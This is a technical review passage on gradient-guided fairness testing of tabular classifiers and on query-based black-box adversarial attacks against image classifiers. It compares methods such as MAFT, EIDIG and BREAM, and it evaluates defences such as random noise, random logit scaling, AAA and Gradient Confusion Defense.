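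This rule mainly moves both scores towards the boundary, although Zhang and colleagues present it as a way to widen the gap between them. Considering both versions of the input helped in their experiments on text. Variants of ADF based on two ordinary adversarial attacks found 22% and 18% more discriminatory instances than the attacks themselves, which follow the gradient of x alone.

The local phase looks for more instances around each one that the global phase has found. In each trial, it moves one non-protected attribute up or down by 1 at random and checks the labels again. The two versions already have different labels, so the aim now is to change the outputs as little as possible. The chance of choosing attribute a is therefore proportional to

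1 / (|gₐ| + |g′ₐ|)

where g and g′ are the gradients at x and x′. In an example from a census dataset, where the model predicts whether a person earns over $50,000 a year, this rule gives hours worked per week a 61% chance. Lowering the hours from 41 to 40 produces a new discriminatory instance.

In *Efficient white-box fairness testing through gradient search*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2021) made the search faster with a method called EIDIG. It uses the gradient of the output probability instead of the gradient of the loss, adds momentum to the global phase, and recomputes the local probabilities only every few trials. On average, EIDIG found 19.11% more instances than the previous best method, with a speedup of 121.49%.

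The extra instances probably come from the momentum. If p is the probability of the label in question, the gradient of the loss −log p is −∇p/p, a scalar multiple of ∇p. Switching from one gradient to the other saves some computation but does not change which attributes agree in sign.

### Forward differences in MAFT

MAFT, the method of Wang and colleagues, keeps EIDIG's search but estimates each gradient with forward differences of the predicted class's probability. It sends the d perturbed inputs to the model as one batch and the original input x separately.

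Wang and colleagues tested MAFT on seven datasets. Counting each protected attribute separately gives 14 benchmarks. Each model was a six-layer fully connected network. The last column shows the number of queries needed to estimate the gradients at both x and x′, which is 2(d + 1).

| Dataset | Records | Attributes d | Protected | Model accuracy | Queries per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 45,211 | 16 | age | 89.2% | 34 |
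| Census Income | 48,422 | 12 | age, race, gender | 84.3% | 26 |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 24 | age, gender | 78.3% | 50 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 8 | age | 74.0% | 18 |
| Heart Health | 297 | 13 | age, gender | 74.8% | 28 |
| MEPS15 (medical spending) | 15,830 | 137 | age, race, gender | 84.6% | 276 |
| Students | 1,044 | 32 | age, gender | 86.6% | 66 |

With so few attributes, there is little reason to use random directions. On the census data, three Gaussian directions would give an expected cosine similarity of about 0.45, while measuring all 12 attributes takes only nine more queries.

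### Wrong signs in the global phase

The global phase uses only the signs of the two gradients. Suppose that each estimated sign is right with probability 0.9, and that errors at x and x′ are independent. The results for one attribute are then:

| | Move in the right direction | No move | Move in the wrong direction | Spurious move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True signs agree | 81% | 18% | 1% | – |
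| True signs disagree | – | 82% | – | 18% |

When the true signs agree, the search makes on average 81% − 1% = 80% of the progress it would make with exact signs. Following a single gradient with 90% of its signs right would also give 80%. Requiring agreement replaces most wrong moves with no move but leaves average progress unchanged.

The errors at x and x′ are probably correlated, because the two inputs are nearly identical. The correlation does not change the average either. If both signs were always wrong together, the search would move in the right direction 90% of the time and in the wrong direction 10% of the time.

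A spurious move raises one score and lowers the other. This can help by widening the gap between them, making different labels more likely, but it can also narrow the gap. Many of these mistakes matter little because they mostly affect slopes close to zero.

An estimate of exactly zero is a bigger problem. The attribute does not change if either estimate is zero, because the step is zero when both are and the signs disagree when only one is. If rounding removes every measured difference, the search repeats the same input until it runs out of steps.

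Momentum partly reduces the effect of random errors. MAFT, like EIDIG, adds half of the previous running total to each new gradient. If the gradient stays the same and the errors are independent, this improves the ratio of gradient to error by a factor of up to √3. The real gain is probably smaller, because errors from curvature tend to repeat and most successful global searches take fewer than five steps.

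### Small slopes in the local phase

The local phase uses only the absolute values of the slopes. It takes their reciprocals, so the smallest slopes, which also have the largest relative errors, get the most weight.

If |gₐ| + |g′ₐ| is 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 for three attributes, the local phase chooses them with probabilities of 89%, 9% and 2%. An error that lowers the first estimate to 0.005 raises the first attribute's probability to 94%, and one that raises the estimate to 0.015 lowers the probability to 85%. An error of the same size in the largest estimate changes the probabilities by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If rounding makes an estimate exactly zero, its reciprocal is undefined, so the program needs a special rule for zeros.

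These errors can waste trials, but they cannot create false discriminatory instances, because the program checks the model's labels before it records one. They may not waste many trials either. The neighbourhood of a discriminatory instance contains many others, so even a poor choice of attribute often succeeds. In the text experiments of Zhang and colleagues, 82.7% of the distinct local changes chosen at random gave discriminatory instances, compared with 91.7% of those chosen with gradients.

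### Which perturbation sizes worked

Wang and colleagues tried 12 values of h from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10. They ran each setting ten times on several benchmarks, with the numbers of starting inputs and local trials each reduced to 100. They measured how many discriminatory instances MAFT found, how many it found per second, and its success rate, the share of distinct inputs tried that were discriminatory.

MAFT did significantly worse than ADF when h was 10⁻⁶ or smaller. Its results improved as h rose to 10⁻⁵ and were stable above that, with no statistically significant differences up to h = 10. The average number of instances and the average speed were highest at h = 1 and h = 10, but the success rate fell clearly at h = 10. The researchers recommend h = 1.

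Rounding to 32 bits can explain the lower limit. The experiments used TensorFlow 2, which calculates with 32-bit numbers by default. A rounding error of up to e in each output shifts the estimated slope by up to 2e/h, and the computer must also round x + h. The 32-bit numbers between 32 and 64 are about 0.0000038 apart, so adding 0.000001 to 40 gives exactly 40. The next table shows both effects, with e = 0.00000006.

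| h | Possible error in the slope from output rounding | Share of h actually added to 4 | Share of h actually added to 40 | MAFT's results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 12 | 0% | 0% | poor |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.12 | 95% | 0% | worse than ADF |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.012 | 100% | 114% | improved |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.0012 | 100% | 99% | stable |
| 1 | 0.0000001 | 100% | 100% | stable |

If moving an attribute by one unit typically changes the probability by 0.01 to 0.1, the output error is larger than these slopes at h = 10⁻⁶ and smaller than most of them at h = 10⁻⁵. The results improved over the same range. Rounding inside the network has a similar effect. A logit between 4 and 8 can change only in steps of about 5 × 10⁻⁷, so if its slope is 0.5, a perturbation of 10⁻⁶ moves it by about one step.

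With 64-bit calculations, the output error at h = 10⁻¹⁰ would be about 0.000002, so the smallest values of h should have worked. The lower limit therefore fits 32-bit rounding well, although the experiment did not test this explanation by changing the precision.

The drop in success rate at h = 10 probably has a different cause. Many coded attributes have fewer than ten possible values, so adding 10 produces inputs that could never occur. MAFT still found many instances with this setting. Since its success rate was lower, it must have tried more distinct inputs.

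### Why a step of 1 can be better than the true gradient

The formula for the best h gives a very different value from the experiment. With 32-bit outputs and L = 1, the formula gives an h of about 0.0005, and its bound on the truncation error at h = 1 is 0.5. However, the formula measures error relative to the derivative at x, which this search does not particularly need.

The search moves attributes by 1. With h = 1, the forward difference is

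f(x + uᵢ) − f(x)

which is exactly how much the output changes when attribute i rises by one. The true derivative only predicts this change, and curvature can make the prediction wrong.

Suppose an applicant has made two late payments. The model's score stays at 0.62 as the number rises from 2 to 2.4, then falls to 0.50 at 3. The true slope at 2 is zero, which suggests this attribute has no effect. The forward difference with h = 1 is −0.12, the actual effect of a third late payment. No applicant can have 2.4 late payments, so the flat part of the curve doesn't matter.

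By the same reasoning, MAFT could work on random forests, which combine many decision trees. A forest's output is constant between the values at which its trees split, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, but a step of 1 can cross a split and detect a change in the output. This is a prediction, because Wang and colleagues tested only neural networks.

The measurement is exact only for raising a single attribute. The search often lowers attributes, and f(x − uᵢ) may not follow from f(x + uᵢ). This is especially likely for categories, whose codes have no natural order. If occupation 6 is "sales", the effect of switching to occupation 7 is little help in predicting the effect of switching to occupation 5. The global phase also moves several attributes at once, and their effects need not add up. If an attribute is already at its maximum, x + uᵢ is outside the permitted range, and MAFT does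 not move the inputs it uses for its estimates back into range. A service that checks its inputs might reject them, in which case the program could measure f(x) − f(x − uᵢ) instead.

### How MAFT compares with other methods

After choosing h, Wang and colleagues compared MAFT's gradients with the true ones at up to 1,000 inputs per benchmark. The average cosine similarity was above 0.8 on most benchmarks, with many values close to 1. They found similar agreement when they compared the directions of the first global step and the probabilities used in the local phase. If two sets of directions each change ten attributes, a similarity of 0.8 could mean that they have eight changes in common and none in opposite directions.

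With h = 1, a similarity below 1 may simply mean that the slope changes within one unit. In that case, the estimate can guide the next step better than the true gradient.

The main experiment used up to 1,000 starting inputs and 1,000 local trials around each discriminatory instance from the global phase, with three runs per benchmark. It compared MAFT with EIDIG, ADF and AEQUITAS, an older black-box method. AEQUITAS finds its first instances by random sampling, then changes the attributes that have most often led to new instances. It uses the same attribute probabilities for every input, whereas ADF calculates them separately for each one.

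Another black-box method, Symbolic Generation (SG), was too slow for the main experiment, so its results come from the smaller test of different values of h. SG fits a decision tree to the model's behaviour around an input, then uses a constraint solver to find inputs that take a different path through the tree.

| MAFT compared with | Discriminatory instances | Instances per second |
|---|---|---|
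| EIDIG | 5.58% more | 15.91% fewer |
| ADF | 7.92% more | 70.77% more |
| AEQUITAS | 1,369% more | 28.41% fewer |
| SG | 292% more | 3,158% more |

Comparing MAFT with EIDIG is the most informative test of gradient estimates, because the two methods otherwise use the same search. Neither difference between them was statistically significant. MAFT is faster than ADF because of the improvements it inherits from EIDIG, since a forward-difference estimate takes slightly longer than EIDIG's backpropagation.

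MAFT's large lead over AEQUITAS and SG is weaker evidence that gradients help, because these methods also differ from MAFT in other ways. AEQUITAS, for example, tends to generate the same inputs repeatedly. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, ADF generated several times as many distinct inputs as AEQUITAS, and 41% of them were discriminatory, compared with 18% for AEQUITAS.

All of MAFT's results come from small, fully connected networks and tabular data. Text would be harder. Zhang and colleagues represented each word as a list of 50 numbers, so a comment of 81 words, the average length in one of their datasets, has 4,050 values. A tester could not change these values slightly if the service accepted only words. The tester could still replace whole words and measure the effect, but would have to choose the replacements without a gradient.

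### Two forward passes can mean many queries

Wang and colleagues describe their estimate as taking two forward passes, whatever the number of attributes. This measures running time on a tester's own computer, but the batch still counts as d queries, plus one for x.

The local phase recomputes both gradients at most once every five trials, so a million trials could require 200,000 updates. The gradient estimates alone would then take up to 5.2 million queries on the census data and up to 55 million on MEPS15. One image-moderation service charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries, and at that price the estimates for the census data would cost up to about $12,500.

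For a protected attribute with two values, checking a new input for discrimination takes two queries. Estimating the gradients on the census data adds about five queries per trial, so the local phase takes about 3.5 times as many queries as it would if getting the gradients took none.

With a small change, MAFT could also use many of its gradient-estimation queries to test for discrimination. With h = 1, it already queries x + uᵢ and x′ + uᵢ for every attribute i. If i is not protected, these two inputs differ only in protected attributes, so they are discriminatory instances if both are within the permitted range and have different labels. The published algorithm does not compare their labels. On the census data, doing so would give up to 11 extra tests per update without any more queries.

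### Replacing scores with labels

MAFT needs access to the model's scores. For services that return only labels, Wang and colleagues suggest assigning probability 1 to the predicted class and 0 to every other class, a substitute they call simple but coarse.

This would rarely work in the global phase. Far from the decision boundary, changing any single attribute by 1 leaves the label unchanged, so every estimated slope is zero and the search does not move. The program also has no basis for choosing x′, since all variants of x have the same label and therefore the same substitute score.

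Near the boundary, the rule about signs can make the search miss discriminatory instances. Suppose raising attribute i by 1 changes the label of x but not that of x′. The estimated slopes are −1 and 0, so the signs disagree and the search does not change the attribute. Yet x + uᵢ and x′ + uᵢ are discriminatory instances, because they have different labels and differ only in protected attributes. If the step changes both labels, the signs agree and the search moves both inputs across the boundary, where they again have the same label.

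In the local phase, the substitute does give useful information. If raising an attribute leaves both labels unchanged, both of its slopes are zero and the step leads to another discriminatory instance. But the program has already queried both inputs to learn this, so it could record them and skip the gradient estimate.

### Gradients from shadow models

In *Black-Box Fairness Testing with Shadow Models*, Jiang, Shen and colleagues take a different approach to label access. Their method, BREAM, trains small surrogates of the black-box model, called shadow models, and uses their gradients to guide a search like ADF's. It queries the black-box model only to label training data and to check possible discriminatory instances.

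BREAM starts with 500 random inputs. It trains a shadow model on their labels, uses the shadow model's gradients to create more training inputs, and queries the black-box model for their labels. Each time the total number of labelled inputs doubles, BREAM divides them into more clusters and trains a separate shadow model for each. It then devotes more of its search to clusters with a higher share of discriminatory instances. When Jiang and colleagues divided random census inputs into four clusters, this share ranged from 0.5% to 4.5% for gender.

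The next table shows how many discriminatory instances each method found within 50,000 queries. ADF used the true gradient without any query cost.

| Dataset and protected attribute | AEQUITAS | SG | ADF | BREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, age | 932 | 642 | 8,637 | 8,022 |
| Census, age | 672 | 199 | 8,860 | 9,589 |
| Census, gender | 1,362 | 70 | 16,576 | 17,357 |
| Census, race | 1,307 | 148 | 11,345 | 11,981 |
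| Credit, age | 1,609 | 577 | 8,984 | 8,024 |
| Credit, gender | 1,304 | 369 | 16,653 | 15,531 |

On average, BREAM found 99% as many discriminatory instances as ADF and about ten times as many as AEQUITAS. Changing the design of the shadow models altered the number found by at most 9%. BREAM took 79% more time per instance than ADF, which matters little if queries are the main constraint.

BREAM also chooses where to search, so its near tie with ADF does not show that the shadow gradients were nearly exact. A version that kept retraining a single shadow model found fewer instances in most tests. Jiang and colleagues did not test MAFT, but it would probably have done worse than ADF under the same limit, given the number of queries it needs for gradients. BREAM may work less well against services that try to prevent users from copying their models.

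### Searching for more realistic people

The methods described so far can produce records of people who could not exist, because they keep each attribute within its range but do not check combinations of attributes. *Latent Imitator* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with LIMI, which uses a generative network trained on real records. The network turns a list of random numbers into a realistic record, and LIMI searches over these lists instead of over the attributes.

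LIMI generates a million records and queries the model for their classes and scores. It uses the records that score above 0.7 to fit a flat boundary between the two classes in the space of random numbers. It then moves each list of random numbers to that boundary in a single step and tests the resulting record. Because the true boundary is curved, it also tests a point on either side if needed.

In one-hour tests on neural networks, LIMI found an average of 149,711 discriminatory instances, compared with about 8,200 for EIDIG. LIMI's instances also matched the statistics of the original data more closely. LIMI needs no gradient and also works on random forests, but it makes a million queries before its first test, so it is a better choice when time is short than when queries are limited. It also requires data similar to the model's training data.

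### Better starting points and recent methods

Other research suggests that the choice of starting inputs limits these searches more than the accuracy of the gradient does. Ma, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances*, changed only the starting inputs of AEQUITAS, SG, ADF and EIDIG. They trained a second model on data with altered protected attributes and looked for inputs on which the two models gave different outputs. They checked that these inputs were discriminatory and used a varied selection of them as starting points. The average number of discriminatory instances found rose from 1,803 to 3,038.

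*Dissecting Global Search* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined how best to divide the work between the global and local phases. With 100,000 local trials in total, EIDIG found 15,438 discriminatory instances when it made 1,000 trials around each of 100 starting instances. It found 24,834, or 61% more, when it made 200 trials around each of 500. The same change increased the number ADF found by 56%. The comparison doesn't count the computation in the global phase, which is small with true gradients. With forward differences on the census data, ten global steps would take about 260 queries per starting input for the gradients alone, so the best division might be different for MAFT.

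Quan and colleagues then built GRFT, a black-box method that uses no gradients. Its global phase is a genetic algorithm, which combines and randomly alters the best inputs found so far. It favours inputs with the widest gap between their scores before and after the protected attributes change, instead of moving both scores towards the boundary. Its local phase changes attributes at random. On models already repaired to reduce discrimination, GRFT found at least three times as many instances as EIDIG in less than 1% of the time.

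Given this result, MAFT may tie with EIDIG partly because the search does not depend heavily on gradients, whether estimated or true. GRFT still needs access to the model's scores, and its speed advantage alone does not show that it needs fewer queries.

*Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) introduces CausalFT, a framework that improves existing methods by using relationships between attributes. It looks for the non-protected attribute that the protected one most strongly influences. In one census dataset, for example, age affects marital status. During the search, CausalFT lets the two inputs in a pair differ in both of these attributes and perturbs only the other attributes. It then looks for valid pairs that differ only in the protected attribute. Du and Chen added CausalFT to six methods, including ADF, EIDIG, SG and BREAM, and it improved the results in 93% of 1,296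 cases.

These methods treat each person's record separately, so they do not directly apply to graph neural networks, which also use information about connected people. *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (Nasiri, 2025) proposes adapting gradient-guided search to such models by preserving the structure of the connections when generating test inputs.

Gradient-guided searches can find discriminatory instances but cannot prove that none exist. They can also get stuck at local optima or where gradients are close to zero, a problem that *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* notes for ADF and EIDIG. The paper's own method, PyFair, joins two copies of a network that take the same non-protected attributes but separate protected ones. A constraint solver then looks for an input on which the copies disagree.

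PyFair found discriminatory instances even in models that developers had retrained using ADF or EIDIG. If PyFair describes the network exactly and rules out every possible path through both copies of it, it proves that no discriminatory instance exists within the permitted inputs. The proof requires the network's weights, and the number of paths grows so quickly that a complete search is often impractical.

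## Noisy or deliberately altered model outputs

A model's operator can make finite-difference estimates unreliable by altering the scores users receive. Random noise makes each estimate less accurate, but users can average much of it away with more queries. Scores whose slope points the wrong way cause a systematic error that averaging does not remove. Neither defence removes the model's adversarial examples, so a search may fail only because its gradient estimates were bad.

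### Random noise in the scores

Suppose each output contains an independent random error with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The difference between two outputs then has a standard deviation of √2·s. A central difference divides this by 2h, so its standard deviation is

s/(√2·h)

In the bank's model, the slope with respect to income is 0.3. If s = 0.01 and h = 0.01, the estimated slope has a standard deviation of 0.71 and the wrong sign about a third of the time. Increasing h to 0.1 reduces the standard deviation to 0.071, and the sign is then almost always right.

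A larger h increases truncation error, which is at most M·h²/6. The expected squared error is smallest at h = ∛(3s/M), which is the earlier formula with s in place of e. For M = 1, this gives h = 0.31, where noise contributes 0.023 to the error and truncation contributes up to 0.016.

The program can also send each query r times and average the answers, which reduces the standard deviation to

s/(h·√(2r))

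Averaging r repeats at each point takes r times as many queries. At h = 0.01, the program needs 100 repeats at each of the two points, or 200 queries, to get the same standard deviation as two queries at h = 0.1.

With random directions, noise has the same effect as having fewer directions. For small h and k much smaller than d, the squared cosine similarity of a paired estimate falls from k/d to

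(k/d) / (1 + s²/(2h²‖g‖²))

If the gradient has a length of 0.5 and s = 0.01, the program needs three times as many directions at h = 0.01 as it would without noise, and 201 times as many at h = 0.001. Repeating queries shrinks the noise term but leaves fewer queries for new directions, so it does not improve this kind of estimate when the total number of queries is fixed.

### Output randomisation and Random Noise Defense

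*Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2019) proposed an early defence of this kind, which adds Gaussian noise to every class probability before returning it. ZOO is particularly sensitive to such noise because it uses a step size of h = 0.0001. At that step size, noise with s = 0.001 gives the estimated slope of a probability a standard deviation of about 7, and averaging 100 repeats reduces this only to 0.7. In the experiments, noise at about this level blocked ZOO, and averaging up to 100 samples did not help the attack.

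NES, which uses a larger h, tolerated more noise. On 100 ImageNet photographs, its success rate fell from 100% to 73% at s = 0.01 and to 2% at s = 0.1. A white-box attack overcame the defence by averaging a few samples, because backpropagation does not divide the noise by a small h.

Noise can also change the label. The paper's formula for the permitted noise divides by a variance instead of a standard deviation, which makes a large difference when the decision is close. For an applicant with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, s can be at most 0.006 if the chance of changing the label is to stay within 1%. The published formula permits s = 0.066, which would change the label about 41% of the time.

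*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) proposes adding the noise to the input instead. The model evaluates x + ν·v, where v is a new Gaussian vector for each query and ν sets the size of the noise. If the model is roughly linear near x, this changes the output by a random amount with a standard deviation of ν‖g‖. A steeper function increases both the attacker's signal and the noise, so the outcome depends mainly on the ratio ν/h.

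Qin and colleagues prove a theorem about this ratio for attacks that use forward differences along random directions. After T steps, the average squared length of the smoothed function's gradient is at most

C·(ν/h + 1/√2)/√T

where C depends on the input dimension, the permitted change and the steepness of the function. The number of steps that guarantees a given result therefore grows by a factor of (1 + √2·ν/h)². This factor is 5.8 when ν = h and about 860 when ν = 0.02 and h = 0.001.

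*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) points out that the theorem gives an upper bound on the steps an attack needs, whereas a defender wants a lower bound. An attacker can also choose a larger h. With ν = h = 0.01, NES almost never failed on CIFAR-10. Increasing h helps only up to a point, because truncation error grows too. On ImageNet, raising h from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%.

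Qin and colleagues also tested averaging, with ν = 0.02 and h = 0.001 for NES. The table shows how often attacks failed on ImageNet.

| Attack and query limit | 1 query per point | 5 repeats | 10 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, limit grows with repeats | 76.2% | 70.5% | 69.1% |
| NES, fixed limit of 10,000 | 76.2% | 77.5% | 78.1% |
| Square Attack, fixed limit of 10,000 | 35.3% | 20.0% | 17.1% |

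The second row fits the calculation above, in which repeating queries leaves fewer for new directions. Square Attack gains more because it only checks whether a large change improved the score.

When Qin and colleagues tuned both h and the number of repeats for the attacker, noise of ν = 0.02 offered much less protection. NES failed on 5% of CIFAR-10 images and 24.5% of ImageNet images, compared with 1% and 0% without the noise. The noise also lowered the classifiers' accuracy on unaltered images, from 96.6% to 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.9% to 73.0% on ImageNet.

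### Random Logit Scaling

A newer defence avoids this loss of accuracy. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, multiply all the logits by one random positive number m, drawn anew for each query. If pᵢ and pⱼ are two of the original probabilities, the returned ones satisfy

pᵢ′/pⱼ′ = (pᵢ/pⱼ)^m

The larger probability stays larger, so the label never changes, but the gap between the two probabilities can change a lot. With m between 0.5 and 10, the applicant whose approval probability is 0.51 receives a score between 0.505 and 0.599. Raising income by 0.01 changes the true probability by only 0.003.

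The next table shows success rates on CIFAR-10, with up to 10,000 queries per image and a limit of 0.05 on each component. The logit noise has a standard deviation of 1.

| Attack | No defence | Input noise, ν = 0.02 | Logit noise | Scaling, m from 0.5 to 10 | Scaling, m from 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.5% | 88.4% | 87.4% | 79.4% | 73.0% |
| ZO-SignSGD | 94.6% | 75.5% | 79.6% | 64.2% | 65.4% |
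| Bandit | 100% | 54.9% | 51.1% | 25.7% | 1.6% |
| SignHunter | 100% | 60.3% | 43.1% | 18.8% | 17.9% |
| Square Attack | 100% | 79.0% | 66.2% | 59.9% | 43.1% |

Random scaling did best against every attack, but NES still succeeded on most images. On ImageNet, the narrower range of m reduced the success rate of NES from 99.3% to 57.8% and of SignHunter from 100% to 24.5%.

This protection makes the model's confidence scores less reliable. In a well-calibrated model, for example, 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. The average calibration error rose from 2.7% to 4.0% with the narrower range and to 4.5% with the wider one. Dashtbani and colleagues warn that this matters in uses such as medicine, where people may act only on confident predictions.

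The error is still mostly random. With two classes, the average of the returned scores rises whenever the original score rises, so an attacker can find the right direction by repeating each query enough times. Averaging 10 answers per query raised the success rate of Square Attack from 40.5% to 55.5% with the narrower range of m. In separate runs, 100 repeats gave a success rate of 74.1%. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that a capable enough attacker could remove the effect of the randomness.

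They also found that raising the query limit from 1,000 to 10,000 without averaging increased the attack's success rate only from 51.3% to 56.4%. They interpret this as genuine robustness, but the results with averaging suggest that the attack used its extra queries badly.

### Scores with a misleading slope

A systematic error is the same each time a query is repeated. If the model returns scores from a function f̃ instead of f, finite differences estimate the gradient of f̃. More repeats or directions make that estimate more precise but don't remove the systematic error.

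Suppose the bank's service returns scores with slopes of (0.3, 0.4) instead of (0.3, −0.4). An attacker who wants a refusal would then lower both income and debt, in the direction (−0.3, −0.4). The true score rises in that direction, because the benefit of less debt outweighs the loss of income.

*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduced AAA, an early defence based on this principle. AAA divides the margin between the top two logits into intervals. In its simplest version, the reported margin falls as the true margin rises within each interval. With intervals of length 6, a true margin of 5 is reported as 1 and a true margin of 4 as 2. An attacker who reduces the true margin from 5 to 4 sees the reported margin rise from 1 to 2. The reported margin stays positive, so the predicted label does not change.

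An attacker who knows about a regular pattern like this can exploit it. Chen and colleagues designed a wavy version to resist such attackers, but Dashtbani and colleagues raised Square Attack's success rate against it from 45.8% to 81.4% by adapting the search. The average successful attack then took 2,946 queries instead of 115.

Fu and colleagues found the same weakness and proposed Dashed Line Defense, which divides each interval into narrow strips. The returned margin follows the true slope in some strips, reverses it in others, and jumps between strips. On RegNet-Y, an ImageNet classifier, ordinary Square Attack reduced accuracy to 3.1% without a defence and to 76.4% with this one. The most effective of three adapted searches reduced the defended model's accuracy to 66.3%.

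That last figure is weak evidence of how well the defence works, because the same adapted search left the undefended model with 61.5% accuracy. The search sometimes accepts worse inputs to escape traps, which makes it a poor attack even when there are no traps. An attack that combined the strengths of both searches might reduce accuracy much further.

### Gradient Confusion Defense

AAA changes the slope of the margin without considering how each input affects it. The Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD) of Javeri and colleagues uses the model's internals to choose a misleading direction in input space. It wraps an existing model and needs no retraining.

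Let f be the gap between the two highest probabilities, which an attacker tries to reduce. Let y be the model's list of probabilities, ỹ the list that the service returns, and f̃ the gap that the attacker sees. GCD tries to solve this problem for each query:

minimize ∇f(x)·∇f̃(x), subject to Σᵢ|yᵢ − ỹᵢ| ≤ ξ

The returned list must also consist of valid probabilities and keep the same top class. The distortion limit ξ was 0.5 in the experiments. When the inner product is negative, reducing the visible gap tends to increase the true gap.

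The problem is hard to solve directly because ∇f̃ depends on how the returned list changes from one input to the next. GCD therefore assumes that the returned logits respond to the input as the original ones do. Let J be the matrix of slopes of every logit with respect to every input, with one column per class. The best slope of f̃ with respect to the logits then points along

−JᵀJ·∇_z f

where ∇_z f is the gradient of the true gap with respect to the logits. A numerical optimiser looks for a list ỹ whose slope matches this direction as closely as the distortion limit allows. On ImageNet it adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities to save time. GCD then rescales the list to add up to 1 and, if the top class has changed, swaps two values to restore it.

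The assumption may not hold, since two functions can have similar values but very different slopes. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether GCD misleads attackers. GCD adds about 15% to the model's running time.

The next table shows success rates on CIFAR-10 within 1,000 queries. BruSLe is an attack that changes only a few pixels.

| Attack and limit | No defence | Input noise | Random scaling | AAA | GCD |
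|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, Euclidean | 82.7% | 11.6% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Bandit, per component | 98.0% | 41.5% | 25.1% | 38.1% | 28.1% |
| Square Attack, Euclidean | 87.8% | 24.9% | 12.8% | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| Square Attack, per component | 99.4% | 80.5% | 47.3% | 43.4% | 30.7% |
| SignHunter, per component | 99.0% | 66.5% | 21.1% | 32.1% | 14.5% |
| BruSLe, number of pixels | 79.8% | 82.9% | 51.8% | 66.8% | 38.6% |

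GCD gave the lowest success rate in five of the six rows without reducing accuracy on unaltered images. The results on ImageNet were more mixed. On ResNet-50, GCD reduced the success rate of Bandit with a per-component limit from 87.1% to 35.7%. On a vision transformer, GCD reduced Square Attack's success rate from 97.9% to 33.8%, but AAA reduced it to 26.7%. AAA was also more effective than GCD against SignHunter on the vision transformer.

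The angles between the true and visible gradients explain only part of these results. For ten ImageNet photographs, the average angle ranged from 24.5° to 84.4°, with many values near 50°. For ten CIFAR-10 images, the average was around 25° to 28°, compared with 8° to 10° for AAA. These angles are all below 90°, so a small step that reduces the visible gap still tends to reduce the true one. An angle of 50° multiplies the number of random directions needed by 1/cos²(50°), or about 2.4, and an angle of 27° multiplies it by about 1.3.

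Such modest increases would not normally reduce an attack's success from 88% to 4%. Another likely cause is that GCD solves a separate optimisation problem for each query, so the returned scores may jump between nearby inputs. A search can also get stuck where the visible gap is at a minimum but the true gap is not.

Javeri and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how often a search based on trial steps misjudges a step. If the attacker always sees f̃ and θ is the angle between the two functions' gradients, the probability of misjudging a step is at least θ/π minus a correction for curvature. At 50°, θ/π is 28%, but the correction grows with h and d. For a CIFAR-10 image with h = 0.001, the bound is positive only if the two functions' ratios of L to gradient length add up to less than about 0.23.

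GCD distorts confidence scores more than the other defences do. Over 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the distance Σᵢ|yᵢ − ỹᵢ| averaged 0.58, compared with 0.33 for random scaling, 0.28 for AAA and 0.11 for input noise. At a distance of 0.58, a class with an original probability of 0.90 could be returned as 0.61. The average was above the nominal limit of 0.5 and the maximum was 1.25, probably because the rescaling and swapping happen after the optimiser applies the limit.

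Javeri and colleagues then tested two adaptive versions of Square Attack on the vision transformer. One averages ten outputs per query, and the other is the search that Dashtbani and colleagues designed against AAA.

| Defence | Averaging | Search designed against AAA | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 21.9% | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| Random scaling | 36.2% | 23.6% | 36.2% |
| GCD | 24.0% | 30.1% | 30.1% |

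GCD has the lowest figure in the last column, but neither attack was adapted to it. GCD always gives the same answer to the same query, so averaging ten answers wastes nine queries. Both attacks did worse against it than ordinary Square Attack, which succeeded 33.8% of the time. The experiment confirms that averaging does not undo GCD, but does not show how well GCD would work against an attacker who had studied it.

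### Why the adversarial examples remain

Random scaling, Dashed Line Defense and GCD return the model's original label for every input, so any adversarial example for the original model also works against the defended one. The bank's applicant at (0.48, 0.42) still gets a refusal, whatever score the defence returns. Researchers call it gradient obfuscation or gradient masking when a defence hides the slope that leads to an adversarial example but does not move the decision boundary.

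An attacker can then try to avoid the altered scores in two ways. The first is to compute an adversarial example on a surrogate model and send it to the service, which takes a single query. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their defence does not address such transferred examples, and Qin and colleagues exclude them from their study because a suitable surrogate usually requires the same training data. The second is to search using only the predicted labels. Fu and colleagues state that their defence neither helps nor hinders such a search. Javeri and colleagues test neither method. Defences that add noise sometimes change labels, but attacks such as PopSkipJump allow for this.

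The results for AAA show that an attack's success rate can be a misleading measure of robustness. On CIFAR-10, a model with AAA kept 80.6% accuracy under Square Attack, compared with 67.4% for adversarial training, the best earlier defence. But adversarial training makes the model itself harder to fool, whereas Chen and colleagues concede that AAA does not improve worst-case robustness.

The few Square Attacks that succeeded against GCD on CIFAR-10 with a limit on each component took an average of 11 queries, compared with 112 on the undefended model. Many must have succeeded with one of the first patterns they tried, before the misleading scores could have much effect.

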